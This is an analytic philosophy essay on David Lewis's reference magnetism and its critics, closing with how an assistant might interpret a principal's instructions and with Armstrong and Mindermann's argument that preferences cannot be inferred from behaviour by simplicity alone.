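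Merrill treated a class as either eligible or not, but Lewis couldn't find a suitable cutoff. If only perfectly natural properties were eligible, "rabbit" would have nothing to refer to. If every property with a finite definition were eligible, too many highly unnatural ones would qualify. He also pointed out that people can use the word "grue" to talk about grue things. So Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree, and took the correct interpretation to be the one that best balances the eligibility of its referents against its fit with usage. In the 1984 paper, fit meant making the speakers' total theory true.

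Lewis gave no formula for balancing fit against eligibility, but an invented one shows how it might work. Suppose a household has called 100 animals "rabbits", of which 97 were rabbits and three were hares seen from a distance. The meaning "rabbit" fits 97 of these uses, and "rabbit or distant hare" fits all 100. Suppose also that the first meaning has a definition length of 1 and the second a length of 6. Each meaning's score is its fit minus k times its length, where k is the weight given to eligibility.

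| Weight k | Score for "rabbit" | Score for "rabbit or distant hare" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| 0.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| 1 | 96 | 94 |

If k is more than 0.6, 97 − k is greater than 100 − 6k, so the first meaning wins and the household has made three mistakes. With a smaller k, it has made none. Lewis's account doesn't specify k, and he said that the terms of the trade were vague enough to leave some moderate indeterminacy. The lengths are invented too. If the definitions started from physics, both would be enormous, and the second would have to include a definition of hares.

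An interpretation covers a whole language, so Williams proposes adding up the lengths for every word in the vocabulary. He also offers a reason why length should matter to meaning. In 1975, Lewis thought that ordinary standards could be used to choose the better of two grammars that gave every sentence the same truth conditions, but he worried that these standards weren't objective. His theory of the laws of nature had a similar problem. He held that the laws are the generalisations that follow from the theory with the best combination of simplicity and information. But anyone can make a complicated theory look simple by inventing a predicate F that means "is such that the whole theory is true", then stating the theory as "Something is F". Lewis solved this by comparing theories only after writing them in terms of perfectly natural properties. If we compare theories of meaning in the same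 way, the simplest one is roughly the one with the most natural referents. Williams therefore reads eligibility as the ordinary preference for simple theories, with simplicity measured after the theories are written in terms of perfectly natural properties.

If Lewis is right, we have to write both the ordinary theory and the permuted theory about Fasa, who fruns, in the language of natural properties before comparing their simplicity. Without this rule, the permuted theory looked as simple in its own language as the ordinary theory did in English.

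### How speakers can be wrong most of the time

An interpreter who cared only about making people right would always choose "rabbit or distant hare". More generally, since there is a property for every class, there is always one that covers exactly the things people have applied a word to. Charity of this pure kind would never have to convict anyone of misapplying a word. (Lewis's own principle of charity was less indulgent.)

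Adding eligibility allows for speakers to misapply a word, even in most cases. Suppose the household lives on a moor, and 60 of the 100 animals it called "rabbits" were hares. With the same lengths as before, "rabbit" scores 40 − k and the other meaning 100 − 6k, so "rabbit" wins only if k is more than 12, twenty times the earlier threshold. Outweighing a consistent mistake takes a large k because a single extra clause covers all the cases. Suppose instead that the 60 mistakes had nothing in common, and included a cat at dusk, a brown hat and a clump of grass. A meaning that fitted them all would need a clause for each. If each clause added 5 to the length, "rabbit" would win for any k above 0.2.

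Lewis uses the same reasoning to answer Putnam's claim that an ideal theory must be true. If referents have to be reasonably natural, the best interpretation of a theory may make it false, however well the theory fits the observations.

The historical example of "mass" is harder to judge. Before the twentieth century, physicists used the word in ways that fitted both what we now call rest mass and a quantity that also includes kinetic energy. Hartry Field concluded that the word had been indeterminate between the two. Williams points out that people today usually take Newton to have been talking about rest mass, which magnetism could explain if rest mass is the more natural quantity. A causal theory could also explain it, if rest mass alone had the right causal connection with Newton's use of the word. Lewis cited Field's example in 1984 as a case of moderate indeterminacy, so he evidently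 didn't expect naturalness to settle every close case.

In another favourite example, people called whales fish until scientists discovered that they weren't. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, doubts the story, but thinks we could explain it without magnetism even if it were true. Speakers might have understood "fish" to mean something like "member of the most natural class that includes these herrings and carp". Naturalness would then matter because speakers had made it part of the word's meaning. This wouldn't apply to a word like "bachelor", since nobody expects to learn that a man isn't a bachelor by discovering that he lacks some hidden feature that typical bachelors share.

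Schwarz also objects that if naturalness were an external constraint on meaning, people could be wrong about what their own words mean and have no way of finding out. He imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration alone form a far more natural class, so the word might mean only them without anyone knowing. Lewis could reply that an explicit definition counts heavily as usage, so "poiu" would keep its odd meaning. This reply helps less with words that nobody has explicitly defined, including most words in an ordinary instruction.

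### Permuted schemes, quus and rabbit parts

Since a permuted scheme and the ordinary one fit usage equally well, even a tiny weight on eligibility would decide between them. In the world that contained only Clover, Bramble and a hutch, the permuted scheme took "Clover" to refer to Bramble. Bramble is just as eligible a referent, because it is as good a rabbit as Clover. But the meanings the scheme gives to predicates are less eligible. "Is a rabbit" is now true of Bramble and the hutch, which have little in common. Defining this new meaning for a world of any size takes something like "is what the permutation assigns to a rabbit", which contains the definition of a rabbit and adds more. The same happens to almost every other predicate in the language.

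Magnetism therefore excludes permuted schemes more clearly than other rivals, provided that its measure of naturalness works. Williams says only that they are less eligible "prima facie", because he has no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes or string would look like. The verdict also wouldn't persuade someone who denies that naturalness constrains reference, as Lewis came to accept after a discussion with the philosopher Barry Taylor in 1989. He later wrote to his friend J. J. C. Smart, also a philosopher, that he would have liked to win the argument with Putnam but would settle for a draw, which left him free to go on thinking that an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries is wrong.

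Quus looks worse than plus for a similar reason. Lewis discusses quaddition, a close relative of quus, and defends what he calls the naive solution, that adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before and quadding them isn't. Adding isn't perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an extra clause for large numbers.

Kripke's sceptic dismissed simplicity as a guide to which hypothesis is true, but Lewis gives it a different role. He thinks that being the more natural candidate is part of what makes something the content of a thought, not that people happen to prefer natural properties or that interpreters should guess that they do. So the woman who says that 68 + 57 is 125 doesn't need a special mental item that rules out quaddition. If nothing about her favours either function, she means addition by default. She could still intend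 to quadd, but she would have to go out of her way, for example by deciding to quadd to tease philosophers.

This also helps with people who make mistakes. The man who always answers 10 to 6 + 5 is following some function exactly, but it is less natural than addition, so there is a reason to say that he means plus and gets it wrong. His case depends on the weight k because the odd function fits his answers better than addition does, whereas both functions fit the woman's answers equally well. The bent reading of "indoors", on which a hutch counts as indoors below −15 °C, is like the woman's case because it fits the household's past use but needs an extra clause about temperature. We can be fairly confident in rejecting such readings if the extra clause marks a real difference in naturalness. A defender of quus will say that it looks like an extra clause only to people who already think in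 terms of plus.

The result is much less certain for Quine's rabbit parts. In a footnote, Lewis says that rabbit stages, undetached rabbit parts and the single object made up of all rabbits seem "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits. He may have conceded too much, because the deviant manual also has to translate "is the same as" as "belongs to the same rabbit as". In Williams's version, identity is part of the basic vocabulary and needs no definition, whereas the definition of the replacement relation includes the whole definition of a rabbit. Boundaries also favour rabbits, since there is a sharp change where a rabbit meets the air but usually none where one arbitrary part of it meets the next. These considerations probably favour rabbits overall, but only if we add up eligibility in roughly Williams's way. Lewis was willing to leave the question open because he thought a sensible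 realist won't demand perfect determinacy.

### Logical words

The permutation proof kept the meanings of "not", "and" and "everything" fixed. But these words can have bent readings too. Suppose "and" means *and* in sentences of up to a thousand words, but *or* in longer ones. If nobody has used it in a sentence that long, past usage doesn't exclude this reading. Natural properties don't obviously help, because "and" doesn't seem to stand for a property. In 1983, Lewis simply supposed that the logical vocabulary "somehow takes care of itself", and a year later he noted that Putnam had no right to the same assumption.

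Lewis considered very long sentences in *Meaning without Use* (1992). According to Schwarz, he thought that the sentences people use settle the rules of the language, and that the most natural extension of those rules settles the meanings of the remaining sentences. That would exclude the bent "and". This proposal applies naturalness to rules, but leaves open whether one meaning of "and" or "there is" could itself be more natural than another.

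*Sider's Third Realm* (Goldwater, 2014) summarises the American philosopher Theodore Sider's view that expressions of any logical or grammatical category can match the structure of the world well or badly. On this view, "there is" and "and" can match it better or worse, just as "green" matches it better than "grue". This would also fill a gap in Williams's definition of naturalness. A list of natural properties isn't enough to write definitions with, because someone also has to choose the logical words. If some logical words are objectively privileged, that choice isn't arbitrary.

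Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, applies the idea to a dispute about what exists. The paper begins with Peter van Inwagen's question about when several objects make up a further object. Some philosophers answer "always", and so believe in an object made up of the coins in our pockets and the Eiffel Tower. Eli Hirsch argued that charity counts against them. Ordinary speakers would deny that there is any such object, so we should interpret "there is" in a way that makes them right. Sider replied that charity must be weighed against eligibility here too. If there is an especially natural meaning for "there is", ordinary speakers may be using it and be mistaken about what there is, like the household that mistook hares for rabbits.

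Naturalness is harder to explain for logical words such as "there is". Rabbits resemble each other, but there isn't an obvious set of things whose resemblance would make one meaning of "there is" more natural than another. Sider says that logical words represent the world's structure and don't pick out entities. Goldwater argues that this distinction doesn't hold up, and that Sider is committed to a separate realm of logical objects like the one the logician Gottlob Frege believed in.

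### Did Lewis believe it?

Many philosophers attribute reference magnetism to Lewis, but Schwarz argued in *Against magnetism* (2014) that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed it. In most of his work, Lewis explained language by conventions about whole sentences. For example, people try to say "There's a rabbit" only when there is one, and expect others to do the same. These conventions consist partly of beliefs, desires and expectations, so a theory of language must explain what gives those their content.

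Schwarz thinks naturalness matters here. The 1983 paper argues that a person's evidence and behaviour don't settle what she believes and wants. Suppose two possible worlds are alike in everything she ever observes or does. In the first, rabbits go on existing when nobody is looking. In the second, they vanish and come back when somebody looks. Suppose also that a sensible interpretation, given her evidence and behaviour, has her assign the first world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the second a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. A perverse interpretation swaps both sets of numbers, so that she is nearly certain that unobserved rabbits vanish and wants them to. The average value, weighted by probability, is 9 either way. Her choices depend only on averages like this, so the two interpretations explain her behaviour equally well.

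Lewis excluded the perverse interpretation by appealing to charity, which he took to include a presumption that people believe things are green rather than grue. So naturalness affects interpretation through what it is reasonable to think and want. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride call this "content magnetism" and agree with Schwarz that Lewis held it. They disagree with Schwarz about whether Lewis also thought that naturalness directly constrains what words refer to.

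Their evidence is mainly from Lewis's letters. In 1988, he wrote to Peter Forrest, "My view is inegalitarian-descriptivist", meaning that naturalness excludes the worst interpretations and fit decides among the others. In 2001, the year he died, he told Mary Kate McGowan that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires reference magnetism. They also deny that this conflicts with his work on conventions, which gave truth conditions to sentences but left open what single words refer to, and magnetism settled that.

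Schwarz (2019), in *Lewis on magnetism*, replies that the letters fit his reading too. If naturalness helps to fix what people think, it indirectly helps to fix what their words mean, and Lewis could have called that magnetism. Lewis goes on to say in the letter to Forrest that he wasn't sure how much further they could go while ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language. Schwarz accepts that one could use naturalness just to choose between word meanings that give sentences the same truth conditions, but he sees little point in it. The 1984 paper also doesn't defend that use of naturalness, because Putnam's argument was about whether whole theories are true. Schwarz admits that a footnote in a later paper, *Many, but Almost One*, counts against him. There Lewis cites the 1984 paper and says that some things are more eligible than others "to be referents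 or objects of thought".

Brian Weatherson takes a third position in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. He thinks "meaning is use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb for working out what Lewis's theory implies, but not the theory itself. According to Drobňák (2018), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, Weatherson would measure naturalness by how much evidence it takes to form a belief rather than by the length of a definition.

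Lewis said in both papers that it would be better to begin with thought, which favours Schwarz. But the letters are hard to dismiss, because "my view" is a strange way to describe a position adopted only for the sake of argument. The dispute matters beyond the interpretation of Lewis, because the two versions exclude different rivals. If naturalness acts only on beliefs and desires, and conventions then connect these with whole sentences, it can exclude quus and the bent reading of "indoors", which change the truth conditions of sentences. It can't exclude permuted schemes, which keep those truth conditions the same. Only the version that applies naturalness directly to words excludes both kinds of rival. The weaker version would be enough for a principal who only wants the rabbits brought in on a cold night.

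## What are the strongest objections to reference magnetism?

Magnetism can rule out the rival interpretations considered so far fairly easily, because quus, the permuted schemes and the bent reading of "indoors" all seem to add something to the definition of an ordinary reading. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, calls such rivals parasitic. He points out that Lewis's account doesn't guarantee that every deviant interpretation will have a longer definition than the ordinary one.

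Some rival interpretations may be exactly as simple as the ordinary one. The number −1 has two square roots among the complex numbers, *i* and −*i*, and every truth of algebra stays true if they are swapped throughout. If the universe repeated itself endlessly, "Clover" might refer to an identical rabbit in the next repetition. Williams doesn't think either case does much harm to Lewis's view. A little indeterminacy about *i* is tolerable, and even in a repeating universe, the rule that "I" refers to the speaker is slightly shorter than the rule that it refers to the speaker's double. His main objection concerns an interpretation that doesn't start from the ordinary one.

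### Rabbits as numbers

Putnam's argument used the theorem that every consistent theory has a model. In 1949, the logician Leon Henkin found a way to prove it by building the model out of the theory's own words. Williams illustrates this with a theory whose only claims are that there is a dog and that something isn't a dog.

1. Give a name to each thing that the theory says exists, such as "Fido" for the dog and "Betsy" for the other thing.
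2. Add sentences, without contradiction, until the theory contains either each sentence of the language or its negation. If this adds new claims about what exists, name those things too and repeat.
3. Use the names themselves as the objects of the model, counting two names as one object if the theory says they refer to the same thing. "Fido" then refers to the name "Fido".
4. Let "is a dog" be true of a name if the theory contains the sentence that joins them. It is true of "Fido" but not of "Betsy".
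5. Replace the names, one for one, with any objects you like, such as the numbers 0 and 1.

Both sentences are now true, because "is a dog" applies to 0 and not to 1. But the interpretation contains no dogs, and constructing it didn't require knowing what "dog" ordinarily means.

For Williams, the total theory that an interpretation should make true is everything the speakers regard as too obvious to question. If these beliefs are consistent, Henkin's method gives an interpretation on which they are all about numbers and all true. This interpretation therefore fits at least as well as the ordinary one, and better if any of the beliefs are false.

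This interpretation may also be more eligible than the ordinary one. Numbers can serve as codes for sentences, and Paul Bernays showed that arithmetic can describe the whole construction. "Rabbit" is then true of a number *n* if the completed theory contains the sentence that applies "rabbit" to the *n*th name. The definition of "hutch" is the same except for the code of one word. The length of these definitions depends on how complicated the speakers' theory is, not on how complicated rabbits are. The ordinary definition of a rabbit has to be built up from the basic properties of physics, so it may be longer.

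If the physics of the world were more intricate but people went on believing the same obvious things, the ordinary definitions would get longer while the arithmetical ones stayed the same length. If the physics were intricate enough, the arithmetical interpretation would be more eligible and fit at least as well, so it would count as correct on Lewis's theory whatever weight he gave to eligibility. Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, reports that Williams calls worlds like ours in which this happens "Pythagorean worlds". In such a world, "rabbit" would definitely refer to the wrong things, which is worse for Lewis than indeterminacy.

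The argument assumes that arithmetical properties are reasonably natural. Lewis can't easily deny this, because he wants addition to be more natural than quaddition. It also assumes that people's beliefs can be described briefly, compared with the physics. Williams grants Lewis that every ordinary property has a finite definition in terms of physics. If the property of being a rabbit had no such definition, the ordinary interpretation would do even worse.

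Lewis's best reply is that an interpretation must do more than make our sentences true. On his account of conventions, it must make "A rabbit is indoors" true in exactly those possible circumstances in which a rabbit is indoors. Numbers are the same in all circumstances, so an interpretation that gives the sentence a fixed arithmetical meaning makes it true even when no rabbit is indoors. A defender of the arithmetical interpretation could let the meaning vary with the circumstances, but the obvious way to say how it varies is to mention rabbits, which makes the interpretation parasitic again.

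This reply lets "rabbit" refer to rabbits, but naturalness is then used only to choose between word meanings that produce the same truth conditions. Schwarz sees little point in that role and asks why anyone would want those meanings to be objectively natural rather than simple for linguists to work with. A causal constraint would also exclude numbers as referents of "rabbit", since numbers don't cause people to say the word, but Lewis had hoped to manage without such a constraint.

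### How strong is the pull?

The philosopher Jared Warren accepts natural properties for the sake of argument but still rejects reference magnetism. He argues that magnetism's supposed force is arbitrarily weak, and that the best explanation for this weakness is that the force doesn't exist.

Suppose the household on the moor, which called hares "rabbits", learns that most of the animals were hares. If its members say they were wrong, "rabbit" plausibly meant rabbits all along. If they say they call both kinds rabbits, the word plausibly covered both. Each time, their inclinations seem to determine what the word meant, and a fairly slight inclination would be enough. A believer in magnetism can always say that the pull was there but too weak to overcome usage. After enough cases like this, though, someone might find it simpler to say that there was no pull.

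However, even a tiny pull would exclude quus and the permuted schemes, which fit usage no better than the ordinary readings do. So a defender can accept that the pull is tiny and use it only to break ties. Warren's explanation then has to be weighed against the drawback of leaving those ties unbroken. But a tiny pull can't explain how people could misapply a word most of the time, as Lewis's followers wanted, because that explanation requires giving eligibility a large weight.

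### Natural predicates with unnatural logic

Lewis applied naturalness only to predicates and assumed that logical words needed no similar treatment. Sud argues in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* that a believer in magnetism must extend naturalness to logical words too.

Sider had already argued that past use doesn't show that "everything" will mean the same in new sentences. One could reply that the truth conditions of all sentences, including those too long to say, depend on how ideally rational speakers would use them. Sud looks for rival interpretations that agree with the ordinary one about every sentence in the language, because this reply wouldn't rule them out.

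Sud treats "something" as a function that takes the meaning of a predicate and gives the truth condition of a sentence. Given the property of being a rabbit, for example, it gives the condition that there is a rabbit. There are many more functions of this kind than there are collections for "something" to range over. Sud first assumes, roughly, that there are limits to what the language can express, and shows that the meaning of "something" remains radically indeterminate even if the naturalness of predicates fixes what they mean. With a slightly stronger assumption, he shows that the predicates are radically indeterminate as well.

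A toy example suggests how logical words could cause trouble for predicates. Take a language with only two sentences, "Something is a rabbit" and "Something is a hutch". Let "rabbit" mean having mass and "hutch" mean having charge. Then let "something" be a function that turns mass into the condition that there is a rabbit, and charge into the condition that there is a hutch. Both sentences keep their truth conditions. If only predicates count, this interpretation is *more* eligible than the ordinary one, since mass and charge are more natural than rabbits and hutches. All the oddity is in "something", which nobody is scoring. (A real language also has names and compound predicates, which are harder to accommodate.)

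Sud's remedy is to extend naturalness to logical words, as Sider does. Anyone who adopts it then faces Goldwater's problem of explaining, without appealing to a realm of logical objects, what makes one meaning of "there is" more natural than another.

A simpler remedy may be to rely on the logical words already in the fixed language in which Williams measures definitions. In that language, the strange "something" needs a long definition that mentions rabbits and hutches, so it counts against the interpretation after all. But someone has to choose the fixed language's logical words. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, thinks there is a good reason to include an unrestricted "everything", because wanting there to be no suffering is different from wanting there to be none in some region. That reason doesn't exclude Sud's rival interpretations, which give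 every sentence its ordinary truth condition. Williams accepts that there may be no deep reason for choices that make no difference to truth conditions.

### Knowing what is natural

If the measure includes the basic properties of physics, one can fairly ask how speakers could have known about it. The ancient Romans had words for tables and goats but knew nothing about mass and charge. On Lewis's account, what those words referred to still depended partly on how tables and goats were related to these properties.

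Lewis would say that a constraint can hold without anyone knowing about it, as he said to Putnam about causation. But this doesn't explain how anyone knows what their words mean. Tim Button and Jared Warren ask how, if words tend to refer to natural properties, we could learn to recognise those properties well enough to tell when there is a single one for a word to refer to.

A defender can reply that we already rely on an ability of this kind when we learn from experience, as when we expect emeralds to stay green rather than grue. We also change our minds about which properties support good predictions, as people did when they started classifying whales by their anatomy rather than their shape. If the properties that attract words are the same ones that support good predictions, as Sider holds, then recognising them is no more mysterious than learning from experience.

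The reply works as a defence, but it isn't very comforting, because we have to trust our sense of what is natural and hope that it happens to be right. It also gives no support to magnetism. Someone can consider it more probable from the start that emeralds will stay green without believing that green is a reference magnet.

### Could everyone be wrong about Europe?

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, objects to the idea that naturalness fixes reference independently of what speakers think. Lewis had rejected an external causal constraint because causation seemed to matter only when speakers took it to matter, as when we think of Gödel as the person our use of "Gödel" comes from. Chalmers argues that the same is true of naturalness. It seems to matter a lot for "mass", less for "weight" (which might otherwise refer to mass), and even less for "Canberra". These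 differences match speakers' attitudes to the words.

Chalmers then says he sees no reason to believe that naturalness could override the considered judgments of speakers who knew all the relevant facts. The main linguistic evidence for magnetism was speakers' judgments about cases like "gold". When people learn how gold differs from fool's gold, they judge for themselves that "gold" refers only to the element, so naturalness doesn't override their judgment in that case. If it could override such judgments, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, because a rectangle is easier to define than the ragged area on the map, and everyone would be badly wrong about Europe's borders.

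Suppose instead that naturalness never overrides these judgments. The obvious explanation is that naturalness matters only when it is part of what speakers mean. For example, "gold" means something like "the natural kind that this yellow metal belongs to", much as Schwarz suggested for "fish". An external pull towards natural properties then seems unnecessary.

The best reply is again that reference magnetism breaks ties. Chalmers agrees that some external constraint is necessary, because if every word got its reference from a description in other words, Putnam's problem would return. But if speakers' descriptions already mention naturalness wherever it matters, the external constraint only has to fix the reference of the word "natural". Chalmers finds this view elegant but odd, and suggests looking at the roles words play in speakers' inferences and at a few basic concepts whose reference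 is fixed in some other way.

His objection is convincing against a version of reference magnetism strong enough to change what "Europe" refers to, but less convincing against the idea that naturalness has any external role in fixing reference. Chalmers says that speakers' considered judgments about particular pairs of numbers show that "plus" means addition. But Kripke's sceptic uses numbers too long for anyone to take in, so speakers can't make considered judgments about them.

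### Why naturalness?

Williams imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy measures eligibility as Lewis does, starting from natural properties. Cate starts from their permuted counterparts, so her theory assigns words definite but permuted referents. "Clover" refers to Clover according to Sandy and to something else according to Cate, but they agree about when every sentence is true. Since both measures settle reference, a defender of reference magnetism has to explain why Sandy's is the right one.

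One answer is that our word "refers" happens to stand for the relation that Sandy describes. As with radical parochialism, this leaves open whether we have good reason to care about that relation. Williams compares the choice of relation to the choice of traffic rules. He calls driving on the left or the right a deep convention, because neither is much better than the other. A rule that made everyone switch sides at midday would also let people get about, but it would be much more dangerous, so our preference for not switching is only shallowly conventional.

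Williams offers several reasons for thinking that Sandy's theory is better in this way. It is simpler to state. It has people explain things in simpler terms, whereas Cate's turns "The ball fell because someone pushed it" into a remark about the counterparts of the ball and of pushing. It also holds theories of meaning to the same standard of simplicity as other theories. But Williams measures simplicity by natural properties in each case, and Cate would measure it by their counterparts. To justify Sandy's measure, he appeals to Sider's view that the aim of belief is more than truth, and that it is better to believe truths in terms that match the structure of the world.

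The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta has challenged this last step. Suppose a community prefers to think in terms of other properties, related to the natural ones as grue and bleen are to green and blue. The community can also define a rival kind of value that beliefs have when framed in terms of those properties. Sider can say his way of thinking has value, and the community can say theirs has the rival value. Dasgupta asks what makes Sider's preference more objective than theirs.

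Sider replies that the mere existence of this rival set of concepts doesn't make facts stated in ours any less objective, once we understand objectivity properly. This reply has some force, because a fact doesn't stop being a fact when somebody prefers to describe the world in other terms. But it doesn't give the community a reason to change its mind, and Sandy needed to offer Cate such a reason. If nobody can offer one, Lewis and Putnam are closer than they first seemed. Both agree that "cat" refers to cats, but they disagree about whether the world or our own way of thinking makes this so.

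### Tidying up the family photos

The disagreement between Sandy and Cate makes no difference to an assistant, because they agree about when an order has been carried out. Magnetism has a more practical problem with words that don't name anything close to a natural property, as when a principal says, "Tidy the shared folder, archive the old files and put the family photos together."

Being closely related by descent is a fairly natural property close to what "family" means. A strong pull towards it would make "family photos" cover pictures of the principal's biological relatives, including a cousin she has never met, but leave out her husband and her adopted daughter. "Old" might be drawn to the time since a file was created, which would include the deeds to the house, which she still needs, and leave out last month's abandoned drafts. "Tidying" might be drawn to emptying the folder, since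 an empty folder is perhaps the simplest to describe, but she does not mean deleting everything.

In each case the principal could reject the suggested meaning as soon as she heard it. If her words had that meaning anyway because it was more natural, she would be in the same position as the people who were wrong about Europe. So a principal should hope that naturalness has only a weak effect on what her words mean.

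Reference magnetism may also fail to favor any meaning over its rivals. Williams admits that he doesn't "really have a clue" how to define shoes, string and sealing wax in terms of microphysics, and "family photo" is no easier to define. If neither the sensible meaning nor its rivals have a finite definition in those terms, Lewis's measure can't rank any of them as closer to physics than the others.

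Williams suggests a partial answer when he discusses how to compare theories in biology. Their definitions all have to start from physics and are long as a result, but they share that long first part, so it doesn't affect which is longer. In the same way, "family photo" and "family photo, or invoice if it is Tuesday" share nearly all of their definitions, and the bent reading is longer because of its extra clause. As long as the definitions are finite, we can see this without writing them out. Magnetism could therefore exclude absurd readings of everyday words without finding a natural property for each word to name. The assistant still can't use it to work out whether a photo of the dog is a family photo, but the principal can answer that.

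### Three ways to repair the measure

A more ambitious answer is to stop measuring from microphysics. Williams discusses three ways to do this, but each loses something that made Lewis's theory attractive.

The simplest reply is that biology, geology and other sciences have their own perfectly natural properties, wherever there are laws, causes and real similarities. Williams calls this macronaturalism. It gives "rabbit" a short definition, perhaps the shortest possible, and so would make it harder for an interpretation on which words refer to numbers to come out best in a Pythagorean world. It helps much less with "old files", since no science studies them, and it could make the problem worse for "family", since descent is an important relation in biology.

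Macronaturalism also makes the theory less of an explanation. Lewis wanted to explain meaning in terms of facts that had nothing to do with meaning. If every science contributes natural properties, psychology might contribute belief, and the study of language might contribute reference itself. And if being a rabbit is as fundamental as having mass, but an exact physical copy of a rabbit must also be a rabbit, then two supposedly fundamental kinds of fact are connected in a way that needs explaining. Since biological kinds have vague boundaries, treating these kinds as fundamental might also mean that the world itself is vague.

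Comparative naturalness avoids definitions. It takes as basic the fact that green is more natural than grue, without saying how far either is from physics. One could also say that being a family photo is more natural than being either a family photo or a Tuesday invoice. The difficulty is that an interpretation covers many words at once. Williams imagines three interpretations, A, B and C, that give different meanings to three words.

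| Word | Most natural meaning | Next | Least natural meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

Interpretation A gives a more natural meaning than interpretation B to two of three words, B does the same against interpretation C, and C does the same against A. No interpretation is then the most natural overall, just as each candidate in a three-way election can lose to another by majority vote. Lewis could decide by adding up the lengths of the words' definitions, but bare comparisons of naturalness provide nothing to add. One could say that naturalness comes in basic amounts that can be summed, or take the eligibility of whole theories as basic, as Williams prefers. Either way, the theory assumes much of what Lewis tried to explain.

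The third repair keeps Lewis's method of adding up the lengths of definitions but writes the definitions in a language we already use, such as English. Williams calls this parochial eligibility. English has words for shoes, string, families and photos, so definitions of these are very short. Permuted schemes need longer definitions, which makes them clearly less eligible.

Plain English is too crude a starting point, however. It contains the word "refers", so the theory would use reference to explain reference. The theory would also favour the distinctions that English speakers draw. Suppose another community has a colour word that covers slightly bluer shades than "green". English has no short definition of that colour, so the theory might imply that the word meant green and that its speakers kept misapplying it. Some possible people might also live among things that English can't describe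 at all.

Williams therefore proposes to edit the language. He would remove confused terms and words like "refers", and add words for colours and other properties similar to the ones English already names. Removing confused terms has consequences for what past speakers referred to. If the best version of English uses "mass" only for rest mass, because rest mass explains more, then on this theory earlier physicists were referring to rest mass too.

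This gives up the claim that the world alone determines which meanings are eligible. The meaning of "spork" might be eligible if we start from the English of 2000 but not that of 1900, and the meaning of "grue" might be eligible if we start from any English spoken since Goodman coined the word. Williams isn't troubled by this. He thinks several slightly different accounts of reference would be better than none, and that words would still have definite referents. In his later chapter on Lewis, he describes the general trade-off as keeping a theory that applies to every kind of word while compromising on metaphysical principle.

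Measuring eligibility by the principal's own categories and interests is probably the most sensible guide for an assistant interpreting instructions, but as a theory of reference it has a problem that Williams's version avoids. On this measure, the way her household groups its pictures would make a meaning of "family photos" eligible, and biology would carry no special weight. Williams states his theory in edited English and takes its words at face value, as Quine advised. A theorist who relies on the principal's categories must first identify them, and doing so by what her words refer to assumes what the theory was supposed to explain. The theorist could instead look at how she sorts pictures, but the only evidence would be her past sorting, which a bent reading fits equally well.

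## Can we tell whether an AI system has learned the concept a word picks out?

Suppose the principal shows an assistant a few thousand pictures that she has sorted into family photos and the rest. She took all the family photos with her own phone, and other people sent her the rest. The assistant learns to sort the pictures exactly as she did. It may have learned to recognise her family or to recognise pictures from her phone, since the training pictures fit both.

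This is ordinary underdetermination, as with the classifier that attached "wolf" to snow, and a school portrait of her daughter would reveal the mistake. But testing on new cases doesn't always work. Sometimes two hypotheses about a person agree about everything she would ever do, and sometimes two hypotheses differ only in cases where nobody checking the answers knows which is right.

### One person, opposite desires

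*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a machine that tries to infer a person's preferences from her behaviour. Like Quine's linguist, the machine is given complete behavioural data, in this case her policy, which is the action she would take in every situation. It has to split this policy into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her forgetfulness and bias. A pair of p and R fits if applying p to R gives her policy.

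Take a woman who brings her rabbits in every evening except Friday, when she goes out with friends. All of these pairs fit:

| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The rabbits indoors every night | Sensibly, but she forgets on Fridays |
| Reversed | The rabbits outdoors every night | She turns her wishes upside down, then acts on the result as the reasonable planner would |
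| Perfectly rational | Whatever she in fact does, including leaving them out on Fridays | She always takes the best action |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid whatever she in fact does | She always takes the worst action |
| No preferences | Nothing | She follows her routine whatever the rewards are |

The reversed reading works for any pair of a planner p and a reward function R. Let −p be the planner that changes the sign of any reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Given −R, −p produces p(R), the same policy as before.

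Simplicity gives little reason to choose the reasonable reading over the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The two readings differ only by two changes of sign, so neither can be much simpler than the other. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about the last three readings has three steps.

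1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short extra program can build each of the last three readings from the policy. They are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
3. The reasonable reading contains more information than the policy, because it implies exactly how far each action falls short of what she wants. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and a complete account would have to cover why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

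The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people in different cultures judge the same behaviour differently, and that one person may change her mind about whether a choice was rational. The other steps depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable pair has the code "0", which is the same problem as with Fasa and fruns. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations like changing a sign or finding a maximum have short code.

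If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a preference for simplicity can't even break ties between readings of people's behaviour, because it favours the wrong ones. Williams had the same worry about interpreting words as referring to numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, which it can't derive from observation. They infer that people already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

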